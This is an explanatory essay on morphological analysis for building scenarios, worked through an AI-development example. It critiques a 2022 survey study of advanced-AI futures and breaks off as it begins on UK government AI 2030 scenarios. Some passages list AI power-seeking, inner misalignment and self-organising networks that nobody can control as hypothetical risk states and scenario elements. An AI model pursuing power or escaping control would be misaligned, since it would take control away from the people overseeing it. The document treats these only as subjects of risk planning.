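# Structured scenario methods for mapping possible paths of AI development

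## How structured scenario methods work

A scenario describes one possible future state of a subject, such as a country's security, an energy market, or the development of artificial intelligence. Planners write scenarios in sets so that they can test a decision against several different futures before committing to it. Structured scenario methods are procedures for building these sets. Analysts choose variables, which are factors that seem both important and uncertain, and list a few possible states for each. They then work out which combinations of states could occur together, and write up a few of those combinations as contrasting futures.

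A forecast states what will happen or how probable it is, while a scenario describes something that might happen. In *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, Johansen includes a scenario in a set if it could happen under certain assumptions about the surrounding world, however improbable it is. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) accordingly assigns no probabilities to its ten scenarios for the next thousand years of human technology. Scenario planners also allow for changes in how the underlying system works. Most forecasting models, by contrast, project historical trends forward, as the British Government Office for Science explains in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024). Their users can vary an assumption such as economic growth to get high, medium and low results, but the model's representation of the system stays fixed, and the model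 becomes less reliable as the world changes.

A scenario set cannot be scored like a forecast, because its writers never said which future they expected. Later events can still show whether the analysts chose the variables that mattered, and whether the world ended up in a combination of values they had kept, one they had thrown out, or a situation their variables could not express.

### Beyond two axes and four boxes

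The most familiar way to build a set of scenarios is to combine two variables in a two-by-two grid. In the procedure that the Government Office for Science teaches to civil servants, a workshop starts from at least ten "critical uncertainties", meaning drivers of change that are both important and hard to predict. Participants turn each one into an axis between two opposite outcomes, sort the axes into two independent categories, and choose one from each. Crossing the two axes gives four quadrants, each a different future, which is few enough for a minister to remember. The group describes daily life, politics and the economy in each quadrant, names it, discusses it and writes it up. The workshop takes at least four or five hours.

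The office's own example, a study of how British society might change by 2050, shows what the matrix leaves out. One axis ran from low to high growth and technological progress, the other from low to high social cohesion and trust in institutions. Each axis combined three narrower uncertainties. High growth, for instance, went together with cheap low-carbon transport, investment in new buildings that meet the net-zero target, and steady productivity gains. Six uncertainties with two outcomes each have 64 combinations, but the matrix has room for only four. It has no box for a future with strong productivity growth in which high-carbon transport remains the cheapest choice, although such a future is conceivable.

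A planner mapping AI development might cross the pace of progress with the strength of international agreement. This gives four quadrants, but the planner must still decide in each how many companies build the strongest systems. Because the matrix doesn't include that decision, the scenario writer makes it without stating it, and may well make it the same way every time. In *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025), the Government Office for Science notes that planners can use more axes where they want more nuance. However, a workshop can't fill in a drawing with four or five axes by hand.

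Johansen, who works on long-term defence planning in Norway, also argues that the convention of at most four scenarios, together with the habit of deriving each from the forces now driving events, pushes scenario sets toward observable trends and likely developments. He grants that this reasoning can work well. Analysts at Shell saw by 1972 that demand for oil was outrunning supply and that only ten years of low growth would bring the two back into line, so they could drop stable low prices from their scenarios. But defence planners have to prepare for wars, which do not follow from trends in this way. He proposes listing every combination before removing any, and giving a reason for each removal.

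That remedy is morphological analysis, which is older than most scenario planning. The Swiss-American astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky (1898–1974) devised it as a general way to study how the parts of a problem can fit together, and used it on questions from astronomy to technological forecasting. *On a Morphology of Contact Scenario Space* (Voros, 2017) dates his work on it from the 1930s. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) places it in the late 1940s at the California Institute of Technology, and traces its spread from engineering design to policy analysis through about 80 published articles. The core idea is older, and *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) credits Leibniz with the first systematic use of it.

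Tom Ritchey did the most to apply the method to public policy. Zwicky and his successor Russell Rhyne had worked by hand, which limited the number of variables and the subtlety of the judgements. Computer support became available in the mid-1990s, and Ritchey has since directed more than 100 projects for Swedish agencies, companies and non-governmental organisations, according to the Swedish Morphological Society, which he founded. The projects typically dealt with problems that had several interested parties and few usable numbers, such as the future of Sweden's bomb shelters and the readiness of its rescue services for chemical accidents.

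### Variables, states and configurations

Analysts first state the problem exactly, then choose the variables, which no formula can do for them. Johansen takes his criteria from Maria Stenström, who holds that good variables are meaningful, equally important, abstract, straightforward, independent of each other and rich in internal connections. Variables are independent if their definitions don't overlap, so that no two measure the same thing. They can still be connected, because one variable's state may rule out a state of another in the real world. Voros reports that Rhyne also limited the number of variables to six or seven so that a person could hold a whole combination in mind at once.

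The next step is to define each variable's possible states, which should cover everything the variable could do without overlapping. Johansen's group found it useful to fix the two extremes first and then decide how many steps belonged between them. How general the states should be depends on the time horizon. Broad states remain usable for longer, but they describe any particular future in less detail. Haqq-Misra and colleagues, looking a thousand years ahead, gave the world economy just two states, scarcity and non-scarcity, because they did not expect today's economic ideologies to last that long.

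A small AI example can show how the rest of the procedure works. It involves frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its thresholds, the measurable conditions that determine which state a variable is in, are only illustrative.

| Variable | States | Possible thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | slows, continues, accelerates | below, on or above the trend of the previous three years |
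| Frontier developers | few, many | up to three developers within six months of the leader; four or more |
| Gap between open-weight and closed models | wide, narrow | best open-weight model more than a year behind; a year or less |
| International agreement | none, partial, binding | no agreement; anything in between; verified obligations on every country with a frontier developer |

A configuration is one choice of state for every variable, such as "continues, few, wide, partial". The number of configurations is the product of the numbers of states. For n variables with v₁, v₂, … vₙ states:

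configurations = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

Here that gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36. A patient group could read through 36 configurations one by one. It could not do so with a field of realistic size, and so analysts judge pairs of states instead. If two states cannot occur together, every configuration that contains both of them falls at once. The number of pairs to judge is the sum, over all pairs of variables, of the products of their numbers of states:

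pairs = v₁v₂ + v₁v₃ + … + vₙ₋₁vₙ

The four variables form six pairs. Pace and developers require 3 × 2 = 6 judgements, pace and gap 6, pace and agreement 9, developers and gap 4, developers and agreement 6, and gap and agreement 6. The total is 37, one more than the number of configurations, so checking pairs saves no work in a field this small.

Judging pairs of states instead of whole configurations saves more work as variables are added, because a new variable multiplies the number of configurations by its number of states but only adds to the number of pairs. Nine yes-or-no variables have 2⁹ = 512 configurations. They form 36 pairs of variables, each requiring four judgements, for a total of 144. A tenth yes-or-no variable doubles the configurations to 1,024 but adds only 36 judgements, for a total of 180. The gap grows much faster when variables have more states, as the four-state columns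 below show. These columns follow a table in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015).

| Variables | Configurations, two states each | Pairs, two states each | Configurations, four states each | Pairs, four states each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 64 | 48 |
| 5 | 32 | 40 | 1,024 | 160 |
| 7 | 128 | 84 | 16,384 | 336 |
| 9 | 512 | 144 | 262,144 | 576 |

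At one minute per judgement, a group would need less than ten hours to judge the 576 pairs in the bottom row, but more than two years of eight-hour days to judge the 262,144 configurations.

### Judging the pairs

The group checks consistency one pair of variables at a time. It first asks whether the two variables constrain each other directly. If they do, it takes each possible pairing of their states and asks whether the two states could coexist. For example, it judges whether a binding agreement and slow progress can both be true, not whether the agreement slows progress or slow progress makes the agreement easier to sign. Cross-impact balance, a related method, scores how strongly each state promotes or hinders the others. Ritchey calls the consistency check a "garbage detector" because a first attempt usually reveals that some variable is too vague to judge, and the group has to redefine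 it.

Suppose the group working on the AI example rejects two pairs. It decides that "few" frontier developers cannot coexist with a "narrow" gap because, if anyone can download a model close to the best, other well-funded companies will build on it and join the frontier. It also decides that progress which "accelerates" cannot coexist with a "binding" agreement, since governments would sign such an agreement to hold progress back.

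The first exclusion removes every configuration with "few" and "narrow". These can combine with any of three states of pace and three of agreement, so it removes 3 × 3 = 9 configurations. The second removes the 2 × 2 = 4 configurations with "accelerates" and "binding". Both exclusions remove "accelerates, few, narrow, binding", which is counted only once, so together they remove 9 + 4 − 1 = 12 configurations and leave 24.

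Two of the 37 judgements have removed a third of the configurations. Such large reductions are normal when variables have few states, because rejecting one pair of states removes 1/(m × n) of all configurations, where m and n are the numbers of states of the two variables. Rejecting "few" with "narrow" removes a quarter, and rejecting "accelerates" with "binding" removes a ninth. *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling* (Kempf, 2015) gives a larger toy example, planning a group holiday, in which rejecting 43 of 397 pairs removed 71 percent of 16,200 configurations. Later exclusions remove less than early ones because many of the configurations they rule out are already gone.

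Each judgement therefore matters a great deal, and both of these are open to dispute. One of the three leading developers could publish its own weights, perhaps to undercut the other two, and the gap would be narrow while the frontier stayed as exclusive as before. Downloading a model also doesn't give anyone the computing power to train its successor. The thresholds weaken the case for the exclusion too, because an open-weight model ten months behind counts as "narrow" without making anybody a frontier developer. The second pair may also be compatible, because a binding agreement might cover weapons, testing or accident reporting and leave the pace of research alone. Governments might even sign it because progress was accelerating, and it might then take years to have any effect.

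If only the objections to the first exclusion succeed, 32 configurations remain instead of 24. If only the objections to the second succeed, 27 remain. If both sets of objections succeed, all 36 remain.

Real projects face this risk too. The Norwegian study that Johansen describes had four variables for threats to the country: the actor, its goal, its method and its means. These variables gave 768 configurations and 176 pairs of values, and the consistency check left 12 configurations. The group rejected the pair in which a state takes military control of the whole of Norway. It could find only one candidate, Russia, and judged that Russia lacked the capacity, given the time a build-up would need and the defence that Norway and NATO could mount in the meantime. That judgement also ruled out every scenario in which an attacker seeks to overthrow the Norwegian government, because the group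 held that this required full control of the territory. Johansen adds in a footnote that changing the assessment of any pair would change the outcome, and recommends testing alternative judgements. An exclusion like this can be reasonable when a group makes it and look doubtful ten years later, but it has the great merit that readers can find it and dispute it.

### Three grounds for exclusion

Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for rejecting a pair, and the differences matter more than the common "X" in the matrix suggests.

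Two states are logically contradictory when their meanings rule each other out, so no evidence could reconcile them. In one model of Swedish bomb shelters, the variable for where to build had the state "only largest cities", which contradicted another variable's state of equal shelter quality for everyone. Logical contradictions usually account for a small share of the combinations a model excludes.

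Empirical implausibility depends on what people know about the world, including the current state of technology. In a study of disaster planning, Ritchey's group ruled out earthquake prevention, which he describes as not possible "yet". An empirical exclusion holds only as long as the knowledge behind it, which may not be long when a technology is changing fast.

The third ground for excluding a combination is undesirability. Fire chiefs in the rescue-services project rejected expensive specialised equipment for crews without the training to use it, because they thought the combination was bad policy, though possible. This exclusion made sense because the rescue services controlled the resources being modelled and the purpose was to find good arrangements. In a model of the outside world, such exclusions would do harm. Many people consider accelerating progress with no international agreement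 dangerous, but a group that excluded it for that reason would lose three of the 24 surviving AI configurations, very likely the ones for which a government most needs a plan. Ritchey accepts normative exclusions but, in his 2022 overview, wants analysts to use them carefully and label them as normative. Johansen's procedure allows only logical and empirical grounds, which seems the better rule for scenarios about events that the planner does not control.

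Both exclusions in the AI example are empirical, though the first could be mistaken for a logical one and would be logical under different definitions. If "few" meant that nobody outside three companies can run a model near the frontier, a narrow gap would contradict it. The same cell can therefore hold either a truth by definition or a guess about industrial economics, depending on a threshold that the finished scenarios may never mention. Ritchey advises writing down the reason for every judgement that is not obvious while the group is still together. This includes the permitted pairs, since a critic may fairly ask for an example of how the two could coexist.

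Groups can also grade how well each pair fits. Ritchey uses three marks, for pairs that fit well, pairs that are possible but far-fetched, and pairs that are impossible. Kempf describes software in which users score each pair from −3 to 3 and rank whole configurations by their average. A group that was unsure about "accelerates" with "binding" could mark it as far-fetched. It would then have 27 configurations, with three flagged to show readers where the doubt lay. Finer scales risk what Ritchey calls false resolution, where people who can barely tell possible pairs from impossible ones have to choose among seven grades of consistency.

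Beginners tend to exclude too much, often because they treat an indirect link as a direct one. Someone might reason that a binding agreement slows progress, that slower progress lets open-weight developers catch up, and hence that "binding" cannot go with a "wide" gap. But this argument depends on the pace of progress, which is already a variable in the field. Excluding the pair directly would remove another four of the 24 configurations, including futures in which the agreement itself keeps the gap wide by restricting the release of weights.

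The finished matrix also shows which states could be merged. Ritchey would merge two neighbouring states of a variable if they receive the same judgement in every cell. In the AI example, "slows" and "continues" receive identical judgements, as do "none" and "partial". Merging both pairs would reduce the field from 36 configurations to 16, and the surviving configurations from 24 to 9. Whether to merge them depends on whether the states differ in a way that pairwise checks cannot detect.

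### Contradictions that need three states

The consistency check compares states in pairs. It assumes that most inconsistent configurations contain two states that clash, an assumption that Kempf's bachelor's thesis explains unusually clearly. The check misses configurations in which every pair of states is compatible but the full set is not. In Kempf's holiday example, an all-inclusive hotel is possible for ten days, and €500 will pay for either ten days somewhere or an all-inclusive weekend. Every pair is therefore consistent, but no ten-day stay in an all-inclusive hotel costs under €500, and a table of pairs cannot record that. Such contradictions arise wherever several states draw on one limited resource, such as money.

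In the AI example, "slows", "many" and "wide" may also be compatible in pairs but not all together. Progress can be slow with many frontier developers if the industry is mature and the followers have caught up. It can be slow with a wide gap if two companies hold the lead and publish nothing. Many developers can coexist with a wide gap if the frontier moves so fast that each open-weight release is already outdated when it appears. The three values are harder to reconcile together because the explanation for each pair conflicts with the third value. Four or more developers would have to share a frontier that has nearly stopped moving, while all of them keep their weights closed and nobody outside catches up.

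Three of the 24 configurations contain this combination, one for each state of agreement. A critic could argue for keeping the one with "binding", because a verified ban on publishing weights would explain why the gap stays wide. Only two configurations would then be removed, leaving 22, and the contradiction would depend on all four variables. The contradiction also disappears when "continues" replaces "slows", which is a good reason not to merge those two states based on the pairs alone.

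Judging triples of states as well as pairs would catch more inconsistencies, but there are often more triples than configurations. The AI example has 60 triples and 36 configurations, and nine yes-or-no variables have 672 triples and 512 configurations. Kempf's holiday problem still had 1,958 triples to consider after the check of pairs. To narrow these down, he looked at the 20 possible trios of variables and picked six in which he expected inconsistencies, all of them involving cost. He judged 678 triples and rejected 144, which reduced the surviving configurations from 4,641 to 1,786. The exact figures matter little because they reflect one student's opinions about holidays, but they show that a field can pass a careful check of pairs while more than half of the remaining configurations make no sense to the person who checked it.

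Kempf expects few such cases when the variables are properly independent. The AI variables don't meet this condition, because the pace of research, the number of competitors and the openness of models all depend on money and computing power. When checking pairs leaves few enough configurations, Rhyne's simpler practice is to read each one as a whole and ask whether it makes sense. In one case that Kempf cites, checking pairs alone cut 189,000 configurations to fewer than 100. The AI example would require reading 24.

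### From survivors to narratives

Ritchey says that usually between 1 and 10 percent of configurations survive, and the Norwegian study, with 12 out of 768, fits that range. The AI example keeps two thirds. Ritchey expects such a high share in models that look far ahead, because it is hard to exclude distant developments confidently. Voros, who mapped the ways in which humans might discover extraterrestrial life, went further and excluded no pairs in advance, reasoning that nobody knows which relationships hold in uncharted territory. A low survival rate may reflect solid knowledge or a group that found incompatibilities everywhere because it was looking for them, so it is not in itself a sign of quality.

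The surviving configurations also don't show how probable each outcome is. "Many" appears in 16 of the 24 AI configurations and "few" in eight, but this doesn't mean a crowded frontier is twice as likely. The counts differ only because the group excluded the pairing of "few" with "narrow". If the group restored that pairing, "many" and "few" would each appear in 16 configurations.

A set of 24 futures is still too many to use, so analysts group configurations or pick from them. Johansen merged his 12 remaining configurations into six classes. One class, "Terrorist Attack", combined three configurations that differed only in whether a network or an individual attacked and on what scale. The Government Office for Science, in its account of morphological analysis, tells users to develop the combinations whose outcomes affect each other most strongly or interestingly, which is a more subjective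 criterion than consistency. The AI studies have narrowed down their scenarios in quite different ways.

Each chosen configuration then needs a narrative. To turn the table row "Continues, many, narrow, partial" into a scenario, a writer has to say who the developers are, why some of them publish their weights, which governments signed the agreement and which stayed out, and what all this means for a ministry or a company. The writer also has to supply causes and an order of events, because the configuration contains neither and the procedure has deliberately avoided causal reasoning until this point. The consistency check shows, at best, that the four states can coexist. It doesn't support any particular account of how they came about, and two competent writers could give the same row quite different histories.

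## A survey-based morphological study of advanced AI, 2022

A consistency check normally relies on a small group of experts who can agree on what is possible. In *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) argue that this suits established problems in policy or science, but that advanced AI is too controversial and too poorly understood for it. They kept the variables and states of morphological analysis, but asked a broad group of people to rate each state separately, then combined the ratings by computer. All three worked at the National Intelligence University in the United States. The project began as Kilian's master's thesis, and the paper appeared in the journal *Futures* in August 2023.

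### Fourteen variables

Kilian and colleagues chose their variables by consulting specialists and reading widely in AI research. They sorted the variables into three groups: the technology itself, the competition and dangers around it, and the means of controlling it.

| Group | Variable | States |
|---|---|---|
| Technological transition | Capability | low, moderate, AI ecology, AGI |
| | Takeoff | slow, moderate uncontrolled, moderate competitive, fast |
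| | Diffusion | decentralised, multipolar, centralised |
| | Arrival of high-level AI | under 20 years, 20 to 40, over 40 |
| | Accelerant | compute overhang, new insight, embodiment or new data |
| | Paradigm | current, new, hybrid |
| Socio-technical ecology | Race dynamics | cooperation, isolation, monopolisation, arms race |
| | Main class of risk | misuse, failures, structural |
| | Main technical risk | goal misalignment, power-seeking, inner misalignment |
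| Control | Safety techniques | current ones scale up, new ones needed, custom ones for each system |
| | First developer | coalition of states, country, institution, individual |
| | Region | United States and Western Europe, Asia-Pacific, Africa or Latin America |
| | International governance | weak, moderate, strong |
| | Corporate safety governance | decreasing, moderate, strengthened |

"Takeoff" is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to far more powerful AI. A slow takeoff lasts decades, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, as a system repeatedly improves its own design. An "AI ecology" is a population of interacting systems that together reach human or superhuman ability, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a single system as capable as people in every domain. A "compute overhang" occurs when a new algorithm suddenly makes far better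 use of existing computers. "Inner misalignment" occurs when a system learns a substitute for the goal its developers intended, which they may not notice until it behaves unexpectedly.

Kilian and colleagues give the number of states as 47, and in a few places as 42, but their appendix and Kilian's worksheet *AI Alternative Futures*, which respondents could fill in, both list 46 for these variables. Their total of 15,116,544 configurations is also consistent with 46 states, because it equals 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, the number of combinations for four variables with four states each and ten with three. Adding a 47th state to one of the three-state variables would have raised the total to 20,155,392.

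### What the respondents rated

The 46 states form 981 pairs across variables, and judging them all directly would have taken each volunteer more than 16 hours at one minute per pair. Kilian's forum post *AI Alternative Futures* instead asked volunteers to spend less than five minutes on each of two surveys, one on likelihood and one on impact. Respondents rated every state on a five-step scale, and a computer paired the states afterwards.

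Kilian and colleagues sent invitations to AI-risk programmes at universities, AI companies with safety teams, organisations concerned with existential risk, published machine-learning researchers, and forums and conferences on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). They received 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact, perhaps because the impact questions required more speculation and value judgements. Respondents were anonymous and described their own expertise. The researchers acknowledge a strong Western bias in the sample, which may have affected the ratings for region of origin. Western origin scored above 0.60 for likelihood, while Asia-Pacific scored no higher than 0.50.

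The averages run from 0 to 1, and the more disruptive states have high impact scores. The averages for three of the variables were as follows.

| Variable | State | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | under 20 years | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| | 20 to 40 years | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| | over 40 years | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Diffusion | decentralised | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| | multipolar | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| | centralised | 0.75 | 0.38 |
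| Takeoff | slow | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| | moderate uncontrolled | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| | moderate competitive | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| | fast | 0.88 | 0.45 |

An arms race scored 0.86 for impact. Power-seeking by AI systems scored 0.84 for impact and 0.65 for likelihood. Kilian and colleagues had not expected power-seeking to score so high for likelihood, but many of the respondents worked on AI risk and may well rate such dangers highly. Fast takeoff scored lower for likelihood than they had expected. They took this and the low score for centralised diffusion as a sign that researchers were losing confidence in the older picture of AI risk, in which one laboratory suddenly produces a superintelligence.

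The scores can't be probabilities in the ordinary sense. The three arrival periods are meant to exclude one another, so their probabilities can total at most 100 percent, but the ratings add up to 151. The four ratings for takeoff add up to 188. Kilian told respondents to think of plausibility more than probability, and two incompatible outcomes can both be very plausible. However, he also attached percentages to the steps of the scale, and these were inconsistent. In *Instructions*, the online form for likelihood, "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent in the introduction and 91 to 100 percent above the questions. Someone who thought a state 85 percent likely could have chosen "very likely" under the first key and "likely" under the second.

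Impact scores are even harder to interpret. In *Scenario Mapping*, another version of the survey, Kilian asked respondents to pick the most or least of the group when all the states of a variable seemed good, bad or neutral. An impact score is then relative to the other states of the same variable, so 0.8 for a type of takeoff need not mean the same as 0.8 for a region. The direction of the scale was also unclear. The worksheet described it as running from greatly increasing to greatly decreasing security, but the forum post said it ran from greatly increasing to decreasing risk. Most respondents probably guessed what he wanted, since fast takeoff scored far above slow takeoff, but anyone who read the scale the other way pulled the averages towards the middle. Replying to a comment on the post, Kilian called the survey "rather ambiguous".

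The average answer to a clear question can still hide disagreement. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 75 researchers divided their probability among five scenarios of AI-caused catastrophe and an "other" category. On average they rated the scenarios about equally likely, but individual researchers considered some much more likely than others. A planner would likewise want to know whether the 0.45 for fast takeoff comes from people who all consider it a toss-up, or from one camp that strongly expects it and another that dismisses it.

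### Correlations of up to 0.994

Kilian and colleagues next looked for connections between variables. They averaged the scores of each variable's states and calculated the correlations between the averages. A correlation ranges from −1 (one rises as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they rise and fall together). The main class of risk and the main technical risk had a correlation of 0.994. Race dynamics and arrival time each had a correlation of 0.993 with the first developer. The most negative correlation was −0.9, between accelerants and international governance. The researchers treat these numbers as evidence that the variables are interdependent, and suggest that rapid change in one part of the system could influence the others.

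Correlations near 1 are very unusual in opinion data, and averaging over the states of a variable may explain them. Suppose one respondent is certain that high-level AI will arrive within 20 years and another is certain that it will take more than 40. If both give proper probabilities, each assigns 100 percent to one of the three periods and zero to the other two, so both average one third, whichever period they expect. The average does vary with how readily someone gives high ratings, and a person who gives high ratings on one variable probably does so on the next.

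Kilian and colleagues also don't specify how many observations they used to calculate the correlations. For one scatterplot they averaged the responses in bins of ten, which turns 42 responses on impact into about four points. If they calculated the correlations over so few points, many of the high values could be due to chance. With four observations, two unrelated and normally distributed quantities will have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 one time in ten. Fourteen variables form 91 pairs, so about nine pairs would have such correlations by chance.

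The correlations between individual states are more informative. For example, the strong negative correlation between fast takeoff and arrival after 40 years suggests that people tended to doubt one if they found the other likely. The researchers drew a network with the states as points and linked pairs with correlations above 0.6. They then ran a community-detection algorithm, which keeps merging groups of points as long as this increases the share of links inside groups. It found two communities. One contains fast takeoff, centralised diffusion, arrival within 20 years, an arms race, weak governance and falling safety standards. The other includes cooperation, strong governance, arrival after 40 years and a new paradigm.

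These communities look like an alarming and a reassuring view of the future, and planners could learn something from this split in respondents' opinions. But the communities are not configurations, since the second contains both multipolar and decentralised diffusion, and both moderate and strong international governance. A correlation between two opinions also does not show that one development would cause the other.

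### Four futures

The scenarios came from a separate calculation. For each pair of states, Kilian and colleagues averaged the two impact scores and the two likelihood scores. For example, AGI scored 0.74 for impact and 0.51 for likelihood, and a moderate competitive takeoff scored 0.50 and 0.55, so the pair averages 0.62 for impact (which the researchers give as 0.6) and 0.53 for likelihood. After removing combinations they describe as redundant or inconsistent, the researchers had 1,120 pairs.

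They sorted these pairs with k-means, a common clustering algorithm. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and represents every item as a point, in this case with impact and likelihood as its coordinates. The algorithm starts with k centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points and assigns the points again, repeating both steps until the groups stop changing. The procedure tries to make this sum as small as possible:

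total = Σⱼ Σₓ ‖x − μⱼ‖²

Here μⱼ is the centre of group j, and x runs over the points in that group. The result depends on k, which the researchers chose. They note that two to four large groups suit detailed narratives, while a larger number gives tighter groups. They settled on four, assigned each state to the group in which it scored highest, and wrote a future for each group.

| | Balancing Act | Accelerating Change | Shadow Intelligent Networks | Emergence |
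|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | low | moderate | AI ecology | AGI |
| Takeoff | slow | moderate competitive | unexpected | fast |
| Diffusion | decentralised | multipolar | decentralised and multipolar | centralised |
| Arrival | over 40 years | 20 to 40 years | 20 to 40 years | under 20 years |
| Race dynamics | isolation | monopolisation | monopolisation | arms race |
| Region | United States or Europe | the West | the West | East or South Asia |
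| Main danger | misuse | structural | goal misalignment | failures, inner misalignment, power-seeking |

In the Balancing Act scenario, countries turn inward after the COVID-19 pandemic and the large AI companies lose their lead. Cyberattacks become the main danger. Individuals or small groups find a new approach to AI, possibly through quantum machine learning, but advanced systems arrive only after about 2062. Kilian and colleagues consider this future preferable to the other three.

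In the Accelerating Change scenario, technology companies grow into monopolies and displace states as the dominant powers, while AI advances faster than institutions can manage. Embodiment, in which systems learn through real or simulated bodies, drives the transition. Safety standards and governance still improve. The researchers regard this as one of the more plausible futures.

Shadow Intelligent Networks draws on Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services", in which general ability comes from many specialised services rather than one agent. In the scenario, researchers discover that machines communicating across smart grids and other networks can generalise together. The danger is that these networks adapt and organise themselves in ways no one can control.

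The Emergence scenario begins with an arms race in which governments treat AI as a strategic asset and enlist or nationalise leading companies. The current paradigm keeps improving until a compute overhang causes a sudden gain in ability, which happens before 2042 and outside the West. The researchers rate this scenario as somewhat unlikely and its impact as very high.

### Scores in place of consistency judgements

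The averages used to build these futures do not measure whether two states are compatible. Combining the published scores for takeoff speeds and arrival dates shows this.

| Pair | Average impact | Average likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff, over 40 years | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Slow takeoff, under 20 years | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Fast takeoff, under 20 years | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Fast takeoff, over 40 years | 0.61 | 0.44 |

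The worksheet defines slow takeoff as development over "multiple decades or longer", which rules out high-level AI within 20 years. Yet this contradictory pair has the same average likelihood as the natural pair above it. Fast takeoff after 40 years is logically possible, since development following a breakthrough in 2070 could still take only days. But respondents' answers on these two states were strongly negatively correlated, and this pair also gets the same likelihood as its more popular alternative. Averaging discarded the information in the correlations about which states respondents thought belonged together.

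Averaging is also a poor way to estimate how likely a combination is, because two things can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. If fast takeoff had a probability of 0.45 and arrival after 40 years had a probability of 0.43, their joint probability could be anything from 0 to 0.43. The average, 0.44, lies outside that range. Reading the scores as plausibility avoids the conflict with probability theory, but leaves no rule for inferring the plausibility of a pair from that of its parts.

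It is doubtful whether the researchers checked consistency between variables at all. The 14 variables allow 981 pairs of states from different variables, fewer than the 1,120 that supposedly remained after the check. Adding pairs from the same variable only raises the total to 1,035, or to 1,081 if there really were 47 states. A fifteenth variable probably explains the discrepancy. The likelihood form and the appendix both include three speculative routes to superintelligence: an internet that becomes intelligent as a whole, a worldwide network of smart sensors and agents, and a convergence of narrow AI systems. These bring the total to 49 states and 1,119 pairs across variables, one fewer than the stated number. States labeled "ASI 2" and "ASI 3" (for artificial superintelligence) also appear in the network analysis, so the extra variable was evidently used in the calculations.

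If that explanation is right, the consistency step removed only duplicates and pairs of states within a single variable. This fits the researchers' one example of an inconsistent pair, a parameter matched with itself. In that case, 15 million is the size of the field of possible configurations, and the method neither examined those configurations nor reduced them to a consistent set.

Clustering the pairs does not make up for the missing judgements, because k-means only groups pairs with similar scores. A full configuration of 14 variables contains 91 pairs, all of which must be compatible. "Slow takeoff, under 20 years" scores 0.49 for impact and 0.38 for likelihood, and "Centralised diffusion, over 40 years" scores 0.55 and 0.41. K-means would probably group these two pairs together, even though no future can contain both.

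Sorting by score also tends to group dangerous states together. Fast takeoff paired with strong international governance would average a high impact with a presumably lower one and end up among the moderate pairs. None of the four futures includes a sudden breakthrough under an effective international safety regime, although a government might well want to explore one. The futures run broadly from mild to severe, which is useful, but they cover few combinations of states.

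The written scenarios vary in coherence. Emergence is coherent because nearly all its main elements belong to the same community in the network analysis, and an arms race could plausibly go with secrecy and haste. Shadow Intelligent Networks combines distributed and multipolar diffusion, although the appendix defines distributed as widely available through open-source networks and multipolar as developed only by leading companies. Kilian and colleagues also describe its systems as low in capability, but define an AI ecology as reaching human and superhuman levels. The takeoff in Accelerating Change is "uncontrolled" in their summary of the four futures but "competitive" in the full description.

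The study presents some unusual combinations in Accelerating Change as a strength, such as embodiment as the main driver and improving governance despite geopolitical tension. Finding unusual combinations is a good reason to use morphological analysis, but here no one had to explain why the states belonged together, and they may have been combined only because their scores were similar.

Some of these difficulties start with the definitions. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that the states overlap, and they told respondents so on the likelihood form. For example, misuse, failures and structural harm can all occur in the same future. In the appendix, the first arrival period ends in 2040 but the second begins in 2035, and the futures use 2042 and 2062 as boundaries. These inconsistencies matter less in 20-year bands than they would in shorter ones. Variables overlap as well. A "moderate competitive"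 takeoff already includes a competitive race, so it conflicts by definition with "cooperation" under race dynamics. A group that had to judge that pair would have noticed the problem and redefined one of the variables. Ritchey values the check because it prompts such corrections.

Kilian says he wanted to cover the full range of possible AI paths, including those that get little attention, not to predict anything. The survey instructions also describe the project as an exploration. This is a fair answer to the objections that the ratings are rough or that Emergence is improbable. It doesn't justify skipping the consistency judgements, because even an exploratory scenario has to describe something that could happen. Kilian and his colleagues have a stronger argument when they object to relying on one small group. The Norwegian defence study let a few analysts remove whole classes of scenarios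 with a single judgement, and a similar group working on AI could easily have excluded whatever its members found far-fetched.

A survey could also have collected consistency judgements, at least for the most important variables. Takeoff, diffusion and arrival have only 33 pairs of states to compare (12 + 12 + 9), fewer than the 46 states that respondents rated for likelihood. Kilian thought a second round with a workshop might be useful, but the first round had to fit into about six months.

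## The UK government's AI scenarios for 2030, built in 2023 and rebuilt in 2026

The Government Office for Science, like Kilian and his colleagues, had about six months to build its first AI scenarios, but it ran the consistency check that they had skipped. It consulted experts between April and September 2023, ahead of the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted that November. Its *Future risks of frontier AI*, published in October, already included five scenarios for 2030. The full account, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), is dated January 2024, but the office published it only in April 2025. The office then rebuilt the whole set for *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published on 15 June 2026.

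### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science built the 2023 scenarios by combining the workshop method it teaches to civil servants with morphological analysis. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government departments contributed through workshops and reviews. The office listed 27 uncertainties, then grouped them into five variables: capability, access (including ownership and constraints such as scarce chips), safety, the level and distribution of use, and geopolitics.

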